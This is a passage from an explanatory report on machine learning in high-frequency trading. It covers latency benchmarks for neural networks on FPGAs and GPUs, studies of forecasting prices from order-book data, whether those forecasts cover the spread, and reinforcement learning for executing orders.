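Here x_t is the new input, h_(t−1) is the summary of all earlier inputs, and training sets W, U and b. The layer then turns z_t into the new summary h_t. Every step needs the summary from the previous one, so the computer cannot process all the steps at once. It can divide the multiplications within a step among many cores, but the cores must exchange results before the next step starts. Fowler and colleagues explain that CPUs and GPUs do this inefficiently for small models. Each step also uses every weight in U, so fetching the weights can take longer than multiplying them. The design by Fowler and colleagues keeps U in the FPGA's on-chip memory and connects the cores directly.

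In one version of the benchmark, Sumaco, each forecast starts from entirely new data. Groq (2022), a maker of custom AI chips, reported a median time of 54 microseconds per forecast for the small model. This result must be for Sumaco, because NVIDIA was the first to submit results for the other version. Fowler and colleagues' FPGA system finished 99% of its forecasts within 24 microseconds for the small model and 1,350 microseconds for the large one.

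In the other version, Tacana, a window of past data slides forward one step at a time, so most of the input is known before the next message arrives. The system can calculate U h_(t−1) in advance, which leaves much less to do once the message comes. The table shows the time in microseconds within which 99% of Tacana forecasts finished. The GPU figures come from NVIDIA's *Benchmarking Deep Neural Networks for Low-Latency Trading and Rapid Backtesting* and *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets*. The 2023 FPGA figures are those the server maker Supermicro used for comparison, and the latest ones come from STAC.

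| Published | Vendor and hardware | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | NVIDIA, A100 GPU | 35.2 | 68.5 | 640 |
| 2023 | myrtle.ai, FPGA | 5.97 (eight copies running) | 7.73 (four copies running) | 31.0 |
| October 2025 | NVIDIA and Supermicro, GH200 GPU | 4.70 | 7.10 | 15.8 |
| April 2026 | myrtle.ai, AMD FPGA | under 2 | under 3 | under 8 |

The 2025 GPU was faster than the 2023 FPGA, but the 2026 FPGA took at most about half the GPU's time on every model. STAC's public summary gives only upper bounds for the 2026 times. A brief from Supermicro (2026), whose server was part of the test, gives 1.5 microseconds for the small model but no percentile. That figure is above one microsecond, although it appears under the words "Sub-Microsecond Latency".

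Median latencies are harder to find, but on FPGAs they seem to be close to the 99th percentile. STAC reported that the widest gap in the 2022 FPGA audit was 7%, from a median of 26.5 microseconds to a 99th percentile of 28.4. Latency on GPUs varies somewhat more with small models. NVIDIA also ran its own unaudited test on a GPU that needs less power than the GH200, since power is limited in co-located racks. A network with 160,000 weights took 3.5 microseconds on average and 4.3 at the 99th percentile. A network with 16.7 million weights took 13.2 microseconds on average and 14.2 at the 99th percentile.

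That larger network had about 100 times as many weights as the small one but took less than four times as long, because the small network spent most of its time on communication. Passing the input from the CPU to the GPU and the answer back took 2.4 microseconds even with no neural network. However, the larger network occupies nearly the whole GPU, which could otherwise run many small ones.

The Tacana figures leave out the preparation before each message. According to Supermicro, the GH200 made 3,910 forecasts a second with the large model, or one every 256 microseconds. That interval is sixteen times the reported latency, presumably because most of it is spent preparing for the next forecast. If another message arrives during the preparation, its forecast has to wait.

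This could matter, because messages come in bursts. NVIDIA measured the gaps between trades at new prices in Euro Stoxx 50 futures, one of Europe's most active contracts, in October 2022. About 0.6% of the gaps were shorter than 68.5 microseconds, and 8.5% were shorter than 640 microseconds. NVIDIA concluded that GPUs could keep up with the market. But it didn't count new orders and cancellations, which are far more frequent than trades. A delay is also likely to be most costly during a burst.

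### A latency budget

The table uses the audited figures to roughly compare three systems that respond to the same message. The first row gives ADHOC's average, which includes receiving the message, running minimal trading logic and encoding the order.

| Time in nanoseconds | Fixed rule on an FPGA | Small network on an FPGA | Small network on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive, decode, simple rule, encode | 115 | 115 | 115 |
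| Neural-network forecast | none | up to 2,000 | 4,700 |
| Total | 115 | up to 2,115 | 4,815 |

The totals add an average to 99th percentiles from different machines, and they leave out the time needed to compute features and run full risk checks. Still, the forecast takes so much longer than everything else that better measurements would hardly change the comparison. On an exchange where ten participants are within 43 nanoseconds of one another, a firm that responds two microseconds late will lose nearly every race that a simple rule can win.

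A two-microsecond delay, however, is 1/250,000 of the horizon for a forecast of the price half a second ahead. It costs money only when a competitor takes the same opportunity during the delay, which is less likely if the signal is hard to copy.

Moving the model closer to the network can reduce the delay. Myrtle.ai announced in *Myrtle.ai Enables Microsecond ML Inference Latencies Running VOLLO on Napatech SmartNICs* (2025) that its VOLLO software could run models on the network card, sometimes with calculation times below one microsecond. VOLLO supports gradient boosting as well as neural networks. A firm can load a newly trained model without designing a new circuit, which removes much of the usual work of changing an FPGA.

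### Making models smaller

Firms typically train models on GPUs and can then shrink them in several ways before using them. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. An 8-bit format might store each weight as a whole number of hundredths between −127 and 127, so that 0.4137 is stored as 41 and read back as 0.41. Pruning removes weights that have little effect on the forecast. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the forecasts of a large one. This can work better than training the small model on market data alone, because the large model's forecasts contain less noise than actual price moves.

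Some of the audited systems used 16-bit numbers, although NVIDIA's A100 results in the Tacana table used 32-bit ones. Fowler and colleagues trained and ran their models in a 16-bit format, bfloat16. Compared with 32 bits, this halves the memory needed and doubles the number of multiplications their FPGA can do at once. The FPGA had about 32 megabytes (259 megabits) of on-chip memory. The small and medium models fit easily, but the large one needs 60 megabytes even at 16 bits, so they had to keep part of it in slower external memory.

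Fewer bits also mean larger rounding errors, which STAC measures by comparing the output with that of the same model run with 64-bit numbers. Supermicro reports that errors on the GH200 were 8 to 13 times smaller than on the 2023 FPGA. The number formats probably explain much of the difference, because the GH200 used a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bfloat16, which makes rounding eight times finer. A small rounding error changes a trade only when the forecast is close to the threshold for acting. The benchmark does not test whether the forecasts are right.

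*Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of small and large models on real order books. The models predict whether the mid-price will rise, fall or stay roughly flat for Apple shares, Bank of America shares and European electricity contracts. The paper's own model, MBOFormer, has 7,203 parameters and uses the last 128 individual orders, cancellations and trades. The other models use a series of order-book snapshots, some with extra features. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed moves against false alarms and gives the three outcomes equal weight. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts "flat" scores about 0.2.

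| Model | Parameters | Median time on a laptop CPU | Electricity | Apple | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLOB, small | 7,206 | 0.30 ms | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| TLOB, large | 1.2 million | 2.46 ms | 0.617 | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| MLPLOB | 3.1 million | 3.90 ms | 0.612 | 0.657 | 0.732 |
| MBOFormer | 7,203 | 0.48 ms | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.735 |

These scores are for the shortest horizon, which averages about half a second for Apple, five seconds for Bank of America and two minutes for electricity. Shrinking TLOB to a 167th of its size barely changed its accuracy, even though the small version also used a shorter history. More detailed data helped more than extra parameters did, mainly for electricity. At the longest horizon, ten times as far ahead, the small TLOB was slightly better than the large one in two markets and slightly worse in the third.

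This is encouraging for fast trading, but the evidence is limited. The Apple test covered one day. Schaurecker and colleagues also used price changes from the whole test period to decide how large a move counted as a rise or fall, and they warn that a live system could not do this. The small models were small from the start, so the results do not show how much accuracy a large model loses through quantisation or pruning. The comparison also left out the largest market models, such as TradeFM, which has 524 million parameters.

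Smaller models were also not always faster. MBOFormer took 479 microseconds on the laptop's CPU and 2,500 on its GPU, because starting the calculation on the GPU took longer than the calculation itself. NVIDIA avoided this delay by keeping its program running on the GPU permanently, with the weights already loaded. Its 160,000-weight network, 22 times the size of MBOFormer, ran more than 100 times faster than MBOFormer did on the CPU. The hardware and the type of network also differed, but a firm that shrinks its model without changing its software may gain little speed.

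### Slow models that set the rules for fast circuits

A firm can also run the large model in the background, so that the model's speed doesn't limit how quickly the firm responds. The model updates a few numbers, and a fast circuit applies them when a message arrives.

The cancellation rule from the previous section shows how this might work. A market maker cancels its sell order when the estimated chance of a price rise exceeds 60%. The estimate is a logistic regression on the queue imbalance x, with a weight of 2 and a constant b. The chance exceeds 60% exactly when

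b + 2x > ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

If b is zero, the firm should cancel when x is above 0.203. Since x is the difference between the two queues divided by their sum, this means cancelling when the buyers' queue is more than 1.51 times the sellers' queue. The circuit can check this with one multiplication and one comparison, without calculating a probability. In the small order book, the buyers' queue of 500 is 1.67 times the sellers' queue of 300, so the firm cancels.

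Suppose a large model on a GPU estimates from other markets that prices are more likely to rise over the next second, and raises b to 0.2. The limit falls from 1.51 to 1.23. The GPU sends only the new limit to the FPGA, which then cancels sooner but reacts as quickly as before. The large model can take milliseconds, as long as its estimate stays valid until the next update. If the market changes suddenly before then, the FPGA will still react quickly, but with an outdated limit.

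With this arrangement, fast traders can use models that are far too large for an FPGA. At 16 bits per parameter, TradeFM would need about a gigabyte, over 30 times the on-chip memory of the FPGA that Fowler and colleagues used.

It is less clear how much a fast forecast improves with slower information. Schaurecker and colleagues gave MBOFormer a summary of recent conditions, such as volatility and the average spread. The score for Apple rose by 0.002 to 0.003 at each horizon, but some scores for the other markets fell. The summary came from the same order book, whereas a trading firm could use information from many other markets.

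### Whether the extra speed pays

The STAC audits show that a neural network with 30 million parameters can respond to new market data in less than eight microseconds. In early 2023, the A100 GPU needed 640 microseconds. The claim that firms profit from this speed comes from the vendors. In *Myrtle.ai Halves Latency in Financial Machine Learning Inference Benchmark Record with VOLLO*, myrtle.ai (2026) says its product has run for hundreds of thousands of hours in live trading and is "generating alpha" for many leading firms. It names no firms and gives no profit figures.

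Whether a slower, better forecast pays depends on two things that the benchmarks do not measure:

expected profit per opportunity = chance of getting the trade × average profit per trade

Suppose a simple rule gets half the trades it tries for and earns 0.2 cents a share on them, or 0.1 cents per share attempted. If a neural network takes two microseconds longer and so gets only 10% of the trades, it has to earn 1 cent a share on them to match the simple rule. If it still gets 45%, it needs about 0.22 cents. A firm could estimate how often each system gets the trade and how much it earns per share by running the two side by side in a live market. STAC's tests use recorded or simulated data, so they can't measure how often a competitor would get there first.

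## Tests of price forecasts from order-book data

A slow model can make up for its delay only if it forecasts better than a fast, simple rule. People outside the trading firms can test whether it does, because data vendors sell complete records of order books. Published tests consistently show that prices are partly predictable a few seconds ahead, but their estimates of how predictable vary. Nearly all of them measure forecasts of the mid-price, at which a trader usually cannot buy or sell.

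### The forecasting task

In a typical test, a model receives the last 100 snapshots of the order book. Each snapshot has 40 numbers: the price and the number of shares at each of the ten best levels on each side. The model estimates the chances that the mid-price will rise, fall or stay about the same over a chosen period. Researchers train the model on earlier days and test it on later ones.

These tests usually count the forecast horizon in updates to the order book rather than in seconds. *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) studied the shares of 15 large companies on Nasdaq from 2017 to 2019. Ten updates took less than a second 92% of the time for Apple, but only 46% of the time for the cable company Charter. Forecasting ten updates ahead can therefore be a different task for each share.

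Some models forecast the size of the price change instead of its direction. Their usual score is R-squared, the share of the variation in price changes that the forecasts explain. For a well-calibrated forecast, R-squared is the square of the information coefficient, which is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so a correlation of 0.1 gives an R-squared of 1%.

### Order-flow imbalance

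Queue imbalance, the feature in the earlier logistic-regression example, describes the book at one moment. Order-flow imbalance measures how the book has been changing. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The price impact of order book events*, give every update at the best bid or ask a value

e_n = I(P^B_n ≥ P^B_(n−1)) q^B_n − I(P^B_n ≤ P^B_(n−1)) q^B_(n−1) − I(P^A_n ≤ P^A_(n−1)) q^A_n + I(P^A_n ≥ P^A_(n−1)) q^A_(n−1)

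Here P is a price, q is the number of shares at that price, B and A stand for the bid and the ask, and n indexes the updates. I(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The order-flow imbalance over a period is the sum of these values.

In the small order book from the first section, buyers want 500 shares at $20.00 and sellers offer 300 at $20.01. If somebody buys all 300, the best ask rises to $20.02, so only the last of its two terms counts. The bid has not changed, so its terms cancel (500 − 500), and e is +300. If a buyer had instead cancelled an order for 100 shares at $20.00, e would be 400 − 500 = −100. A market order to sell 100 shares would also give −100, because it shortens the bid queue by the same amount.

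In a simple model where every price level holds D shares, the mid-price should move by the imbalance divided by 2D, measured in ticks. A tick is the smallest amount a quoted price can change, one cent here. With 300 shares at each level, an imbalance of 300 moves the mid-price by half a tick, from $20.005 to $20.01, as in the example.

Cont and colleagues tested how well order-flow imbalance explains price changes, using 50 randomly chosen shares from the S&P 500 index in April 2010. Over ten-second windows, imbalance explained 65% of the variation in mid-price changes on average, and adding a curved term raised this only to 68%. But the orders and the price changes came from the same ten seconds, so the result doesn't show that imbalance can forecast prices. Part of the fit is also circular, because an order-book update that moves the price counts towards both the imbalance and the price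 change. When they removed such updates for some of the shares, the variation explained fell to between 35% and 60%.

A trader would need to know the next ten seconds of orders, which are hard to predict from the previous ten. In the same data, the imbalance in one window was only weakly correlated with the imbalance in the next. Order flow is useful for forecasting mainly over shorter periods, or as an input to a model that finds more complicated patterns in it.

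### How DeepLOB works

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts designed *DeepLOB* (2018) to learn features from raw snapshots, so nobody has to write formulas like the one above. They tested it on a year of data for five London shares, and it became a standard model for comparison. It has about 140,000 parameters and treats the 100 × 40 table of snapshots much like a picture. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the table.

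1. The first filters combine each price with the number of shares at that price, which reduces 40 columns to 20. Further filters span four successive snapshots, so that the network can respond to changes.
2. The next filters combine the ask and the bid at each level, leaving ten columns. Filters across four snapshots follow again.
3. Another filter spans all ten levels and produces a summary of the whole book at each moment.
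4. An "Inception module" applies filters of several lengths side by side, to pick up patterns that last for different amounts of time.
5. An LSTM, the recurrent network in the STAC speed tests, goes through these summaries in order and carries 64 numbers forward.
6. The last layer turns the 64 numbers into three scores, one for each outcome, and converts the scores into probabilities.

The conversion from scores to probabilities divides e^score for each outcome by the sum of e^score for all three. Scores of 0 for a fall, 0.5 for no change and 1 for a rise would give probabilities of about 19%, 31% and 51%.

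The comparison with a picture is imperfect because a column does not always describe the same price. One new order at a better price pushes every other level back by a column, so the second column may describe $20.01 at one moment and $20.02 at the next. Briola and colleagues point out that this can suddenly change the whole input. The problem is greater for shares whose order books have many empty price levels.

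### Shared models and better inputs

An early question was whether each share needs its own model. Sirignano and Cont, in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (2018), trained one network on data from many shares. Its price forecasts on unseen data were better than those of linear and nonlinear models fitted to individual shares. The network also worked on shares missing from its training data. This favours firms that can afford data on the whole market. But a pattern common to so many shares is hard to keep private, because a competitor with data on different shares will find it too.

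In *Deep Order Flow Imbalance*, Kolm, Turiel and Westray compared inputs using 115 Nasdaq shares and found that models trained on order flow forecast significantly better than most models trained on the raw book. Raw prices drift, so if a share rises from $150 to $200 after a network is trained, the new prices may fall outside its training data. Order flow is closer to stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour changes less over time. Ordinary networks trained on order flow matched the best published accuracy. *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022) likewise found predictability at high frequencies "ubiquitous", but strongly dependent on how researchers represent the book.

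Two of the same researchers, Kolm and Westray, later compared design choices systematically in *Deep learning alpha signals from limit order books*. They tested four kinds of neural network, again on 115 shares, and won a 2026 Risk Award for the work. According to Risk.net's profile of the winners, *Buy-side quants of the year*, the more elaborate networks did not help. Kolm thought including the time between updates was probably much more important than using the latest type of network. Converting the data to stationary form by hand also worked better than having a sophisticated model learn the conversion. Forecasts were best for shares with busy order books and fairly stable buying and selling.

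It is less clear how much history a model needs. Sirignano and Cont found that a longer record improved forecasts, whereas Kolm and Westray's forecasts got worse when the record grew from 500 updates to 1,000. Kolm attributes this to traders cancelling and replacing many orders when the price changes, which destroys some of the structure the model has learned. Both results could be right if nearly all the useful information is in the last few hundred updates.

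Kolm and Westray's results, like the earlier comparison of small and large models, give a firm little reason to expect an edge from a larger network. Careful data preparation can still give it one, but competitors can read about these particular improvements in a trade magazine.

### Transformers and models that generate orders

A transformer compares each event directly with earlier ones, while an LSTM relies on a running summary of them. Transformers can also work on individual messages. MBOFormer, the 7,203-parameter model from the speed comparison, receives seven facts about each event, including its type, its size, its distance from the best price and the time since the previous event. Most of this cannot be recovered from a series of snapshots, because different sequences of orders can lead to the same book. In tests by Schaurecker and colleagues on three markets at four horizons, either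 MBOFormer or its larger variant had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations.

*Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (Linna, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) tested LOBERT, a larger transformer that takes in 512 messages at a time. The researchers trained it on seven Nasdaq technology shares and tested it on 156 million messages from February 2026. In forecasts of the average mid-price over the next 100 messages, it had an F1 score of 47.7% and a logarithmic loss of 1.012. A model that always gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance would have a loss of 1.099. These losses mean that LOBERT gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 36%, compared with 33% for the equal-chance model.

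Linna and colleagues then added imaginary orders to the end of real sequences and measured how much the forecast changed. The model ranked the average effects of different kinds of order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is compatible with its weak individual forecasts because averages over many similar events are far easier to predict than a single price move. The model could help a trader estimate how a planned order will affect the price.

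Generative models produce whole future order books or sequences of messages. A trader could forecast the price by generating 1,000 possible futures and counting how many end with a higher price. MarketGPT, which has about 100 million parameters, was trained on 91 million messages to predict the next one. Each generated message becomes part of the input for the next, so errors build up.

Backhouse, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Painting the market*, tried to avoid this by generating 100 future snapshots at once. Their diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible order book remains. It reproduced the general behaviour of Alphabet's order book, but for Intel, whose price changes less often, the generated prices were almost identical. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models*, combined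 a diffusion model with a recurrent network that summarises past snapshots, which improved forecasts of queue sizes.

Researchers judge models that generate order books largely by how closely the output resembles real books, for example in spreads and volumes. A model can do well by this measure without accurately predicting whether the price will rise or fall next. A realistic range of possible outcomes is more directly useful for testing strategies and managing risk than for predicting price direction.

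### Old benchmarks and new data

Many of the highest published scores come from FI-2010, a free dataset covering five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010. Its creators normalised and labelled the 394,337 snapshots before release, so nobody can reconstruct the original order book or test forecasts of a different target.

In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023), Prata, Masi and colleagues rebuilt 15 models and tested them on FI-2010. They then trained and tested the same designs on six Nasdaq shares, using data from ten trading days in July 2021 and ten in February 2022. The table gives average F1 scores in percent for five of the models.

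| Model | Original claim | FI-2010, repeated | Nasdaq, July 2021 | Nasdaq, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransLOB, a transformer | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| BiN-CTABL, a small attention model | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepLOB | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Early convolutional network | 57.9 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| Basic neural network | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |

The best model led the basic network by nearly 35 points on FI-2010, but by less than six on the 2021 data. Most of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2022 therefore disappeared in a newer and more active market. Prata and colleagues think the best models had overfitted FI-2010, meaning that their designs suited peculiarities of that dataset. Some of the shortfall against the original claims may be due to how Prata and colleagues reproduced the models, because several teams had not released their code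 or settings. After simulating trading on the 2021 data, they concluded that profits were "far from guaranteed".

These models are now old, but FI-2010 is still in use. In *TensorLOB*, Gu and Mandic (2026) report that their model was the most accurate of those they compared on FI-2010 at all four horizons. Its accuracy was 83.5% at a horizon of ten events and 74.0% at 20. TensorLOB keeps time, side of the market, price level, and price or quantity as separate dimensions, whereas DeepLOB combines the last three into one row of 40 numbers.

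A forecaster that always predicted "no change" would have been right 70.7% of the time at ten events and 62.1% at 20. TensorLOB made 44% fewer errors than that forecaster at ten events and 31% fewer at 20, but its lead over other good models was small. At ten events, BiN-CTABL reached 82.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between training runs, and gradient boosting reached 78.9%. Several of the other networks scored exactly 70.7% because they had learned to predict "no change" every time, so beating them shows only that a model is better than that constant forecast.

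The test data cover three days in 2010. For years, researchers have chosen model designs by their scores on those same days, so a new record is weaker evidence than it seems. TensorLOB may well be a better design, but showing that would require recent data from other markets.

### Horizons and labels

Predictability usually fades quickly. The table shows the best macro-F1 score among the models Schaurecker and colleagues tried, with each horizon's average length in brackets.

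| Market | Shortest horizon | Twice as long | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.667 (0.45 s) | 0.537 (0.9 s) | 0.445 (2.3 s) | 0.400 (4.5 s) |
| Bank of America | 0.735 (5 s) | 0.592 (10 s) | 0.455 (25 s) | 0.393 (50 s) |
| European electricity | 0.659 (2 min) | 0.586 (4 min) | 0.517 (11 min) | 0.472 (22 min) |

Random guessing would score about 0.33 for the two shares at the longest horizon, so most of the models' advantage for Apple disappears within five seconds. Aït-Sahalia, Fan, Xue and Zhou studied much shorter delays in *How and When Are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (2022). They found that returns were strongly and widely predictable over short horizons, and that forecasts improved when the data were only milliseconds fresher.

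Part of the decline in the table may come from the way researchers define a price move. They often smooth mid-prices, because the raw ones jump up and down. Schaurecker and colleagues, following earlier work, compare the average of the last ten mid-prices with the average of ten later ones. Suppose the mid-price was $20.005 for nine snapshots and has just risen to $20.015. The average of the last ten is $20.006. If the price then stays at $20.015, the later average is 0.9 cents higher, and this can count as a rise. A model can predict that rise by noticing a move that has already happened, but a trader who acts on the forecast earns nothing. At longer horizons, the old move is a smaller part of the total change, so it helps the model less. The comparison between models is still fair, because all of them had the same target.

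FI-2010 has a different problem because its labels compare the current mid-price with the average over the whole horizon. If the price rises by two cents for half the time and then returns to where it started, the average is one cent higher and the outcome can count as a rise, even though a trader who bought at the start and sold at the end would have made nothing. The threshold for a rise or fall also has no connection to trading costs. It was chosen to make the three outcomes about equally common at one of the horizons.

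### Accurate forecasts that are hard to use

Briola and colleagues defined a rise or fall as a change in the mid-price of at least one cent, without smoothing. They ran DeepLOB on their 15 shares and found that its success depended mostly on the spread. The spread was nearly always one tick for Bank of America and Coca-Cola, but averaged 44 to 79 ticks for Alphabet, whose shares cost around $1,000.

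They scored the forecasts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. They also proposed a measure of how many trades the forecasts would have got right. A trader buys at the first forecast of a rise, holds until the first forecast of a fall, then sells and bets on the fall. The same rule applied to the actual price moves gives the ideal trades. The measure is

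p_T = matching trades / (ideal trades + forecast trades − matching trades)

A short example by Briola and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ. A model that classified 9 of 13 moments correctly missed one rise completely and got none of the three ideal trades. Another model classified only 4 correctly, but those included one in each rise and fall, and it got all three trades.

| Average spread | Correlation at 10 / 50 / 100 updates | p_T at 10 / 50 / 100 updates |
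|---|---|---|
| About three ticks or more (6 shares) | 0.11 / 0.04 / 0.01 | 9% / 4% / 4% |
| In between (3 shares) | 0.13 / 0.09 / 0.04 | 14% / 9% / 5% |
| Up to about 1.5 ticks (6 shares) | 0.29 / 0.36 / 0.26 | 10% / 15% / 15% |

For shares with a narrow spread, the forecasts were much better and did not get steadily worse as the horizon lengthened. Prices of these shares seldom move within ten updates, so a somewhat longer horizon includes more moves to predict. Even so, p_T never averaged more than 15%. The measure is strict because missed trades lower it even though they lose no money, so a low value does not prove that the forecasts would lose money.

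The published counts and error rates imply that, for the six narrow-spread shares, the price did not move by a cent over ten updates in about 86% of cases. Always predicting "no change" would therefore have been right more often than DeepLOB, which was right about 71% of the time. DeepLOB was still more useful. When it predicted a rise, the price rose in 22% of cases, fell in 7% and did neither in 71%, whereas it rose in only 7% of cases overall.

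If each move was one cent, the average gain after a predicted rise was 0.22 − 0.07 = 0.15 cents. Half the spread on these shares was more than 0.5 cents, so a trader who bought at the ask on every such forecast would have lost money, even though the model roughly tripled the chance of picking a rise. Acting only on the model's most confident forecasts might not have helped. When Briola and colleagues discarded less confident forecasts, p_T fell, because the missing signals were often the ones needed to open or close a trade.

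### Whether a forecast covers the spread

Suppose the best bid is $100.00 and the best ask is $100.01, so the mid-price is $100.005. A model forecasts that the mid-price will rise by 0.3 cents, to $100.008. A trader who buys at the ask pays 0.2 cents more than the forecast price, and selling at the bid afterwards would cost another half a cent. A market maker whose waiting buy order fills at $100.00 pays 0.8 cents less than the forecast price.

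Adverse selection can remove nearly all of that 0.8 cents. Say the forecast means a 65% chance that both quotes rise by one cent and a 35% chance that both fall by one cent (0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30). If they fall, sellers have used up the bids at $100.00, and the market maker's order always fills. If they rise, few people were selling, and the order fills perhaps one time in five. A share bought at $100.00 is then worth 1.5 cents more than it cost after a rise, and half a cent less after a fall. The expected profit on each order is

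0.65 × 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.02 cents

The table gives the expected profit in cents per share ordered, measured against the mid-price after the move.

| Chance of a rise | Buy at the ask | Waiting order that always fills | Waiting order that fills as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.20 | +0.80 | +0.02 |
| 50% | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| 35% | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.22 |

The third column shows the result of a careless backtest, which assumes that every waiting order fills. Buying is then profitable even when the model expects the price to fall, because the simulated trader collects the spread without the losses that normally come with it. Briola and colleagues refused to publish simulated profits partly for this reason. A careless backtest also assumes that the trader's own orders leave the market unchanged and reach the exchange in time.

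The market maker can still use the forecast. Suppose the chance of a rise is 65% half the time and 35% the other half. A market maker that leaves its buy order in the book throughout loses 0.10 cents per share on average. If it cancels in time whenever the chance is 35%, it makes 0.01 cents on average. The forecast is useless to someone who wants to buy at the ask and sell again for a profit, but a fund that has already decided to buy saves 0.3 cents a share by buying now rather than after the expected rise.

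Forecasts that are always this strong would have an R-squared of 9%. To break even against the later mid-price, a trader buying at the ask would need a 75% chance of a rise, which corresponds to an R-squared of 25%. With an exchange fee of 0.3 cents a share, the trader would need a 90% chance, or an R-squared of 64%. Cont and colleagues achieved about that R-squared when they already knew which orders had arrived. Real forecasts vary in strength, so a trader can wait for the few that are strong enough, or for moments when larger moves are likely.

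The result for the waiting order depends heavily on the assumption that it fills one time in five when the price rises. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) explains that the time until an order fills depends on its place in the queue, wider market activity and the orders that arrive after it. A firm nearer the front of the queue might fill half the time when the price rises. Even without a forecast, it would then earn about 0.13 cents per share ordered (0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5), six times what the firm further back earns on its best orders using the model.

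## Experiments with algorithms that learn to execute orders and make markets

A trader with a forecast must still choose the size, price and timing of each order, and each choice limits later ones. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it trains a program on the result of a whole series of actions. Researchers have used it mainly to execute large orders and to quote prices as a market maker.

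### Trading quickly or slowly

Suppose a fund decides to sell 100,000 shares when the price is $10. If it sells them all at once, it uses up the best bids and gets lower and lower prices. If it spreads the sale over an hour, each part moves the price less, but the price may fall for other reasons before the fund finishes. Traders measure the result by implementation shortfall, which is the value of the shares at the price when the fund decided to sell, minus the money it received.

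Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published the standard model of this trade-off in 2001. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, use a simple version:

price received = mid-price − a × V

next mid-price = mid-price − κ × V + random change

V is the quantity sold in the current period. The temporary impact, a, lowers the price only for that sale, while the permanent impact, κ, lowers it for all later sales too. The table uses their values, 0.2 cents and 0.1 cents per 1,000 shares. It assumes the random change has a standard deviation of 5 cents per period.

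| Schedule | Expected shortfall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 shares at once | $20,000 | $0 |
| 20,000 shares in each of five periods | $8,000 | $5,500 |
| 10,000 shares in each of ten periods | $6,500 | $8,400 |

Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises

expected shortfall + λ × variance of the shortfall

where λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. If λ is zero, ten equal sales are best. As λ rises, the trader should sell more at the start. The even-paced schedule is known as TWAP, for time-weighted average price, and is the usual benchmark for learning programs.

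This model fixes the schedule in advance and ignores the order book. A learning program can instead wait when few buyers are present and sell faster when there are many.

### Learning from recorded order books

Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) ran the first large test of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*. They used 18 months of orders in Amazon, Nvidia and Qualcomm shares from INET, an electronic exchange. They trained a program on 12 months of the data and tested it on the other six. The program had to buy or sell 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes.

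The state, or the information the program uses to decide, consisted of the time left, the number of shares left and, in some versions, facts about the market such as the spread. The action was the price of a single limit order for all the remaining shares, which the program could change four or eight times. The reward was the money from any shares that traded. At the deadline, the program had to trade any remaining shares at market prices. According to *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), execution studies typically reward the program for a lower shortfall or a lower Almgren-Chriss sum.

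Training worked backwards from the deadline, when the program must sell whatever is left and the cost of each leftover quantity is easy to calculate. For the step before, the program tested each price in every recorded order book and averaged the immediate cost plus the cost of selling what remained. Suppose an order at the ask fills 40% of the time and earns 2 basis points relative to the mid-price. When it doesn't fill, the price has usually fallen, and selling at the deadline costs 8 basis points. The expected cost is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4 basis points, so it is better to sell immediately if that costs 3.

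The baseline was "submit and leave", which places one limit order at the best fixed price and trades any unfilled shares at the deadline. Learned policies that used only time and inventory cost 27% to 35% less than the baseline. Adding market information raised the saving to 50% or more. The policies sensibly priced orders more aggressively when more shares remained or less time was left.

Costs fell by a further 8% when the program could use the spread, but by only 0.1% when it could use the queue imbalance. The imbalance predicted the cost of trading, but it barely helped here because the best action was the same whatever the imbalance.

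The savings look large partly because the baseline was weak. The submit-and-leave strategy cannot revise its order, and a handwritten rule that lowered the selling price every 30 seconds might have captured much of the gain. Nevmyvaka and colleagues also left out exchange fees and delays.

### Markets that respond to the program

A deeper limitation of recorded data is that they don't show how other traders would have reacted to the program's orders. If the program sells 5,000 shares in a replay of last Tuesday's order book, the replay can remove the bids that the program hit, but the messages that follow come from traders who never saw the sale. In a live market, other traders might have cancelled their bids or tried to sell first. Nevmyvaka and colleagues kept the effect of the program's own orders in the book during testing, but everyone else's orders still arrived as recorded. The error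 is worse for large orders, where good execution saves the most.

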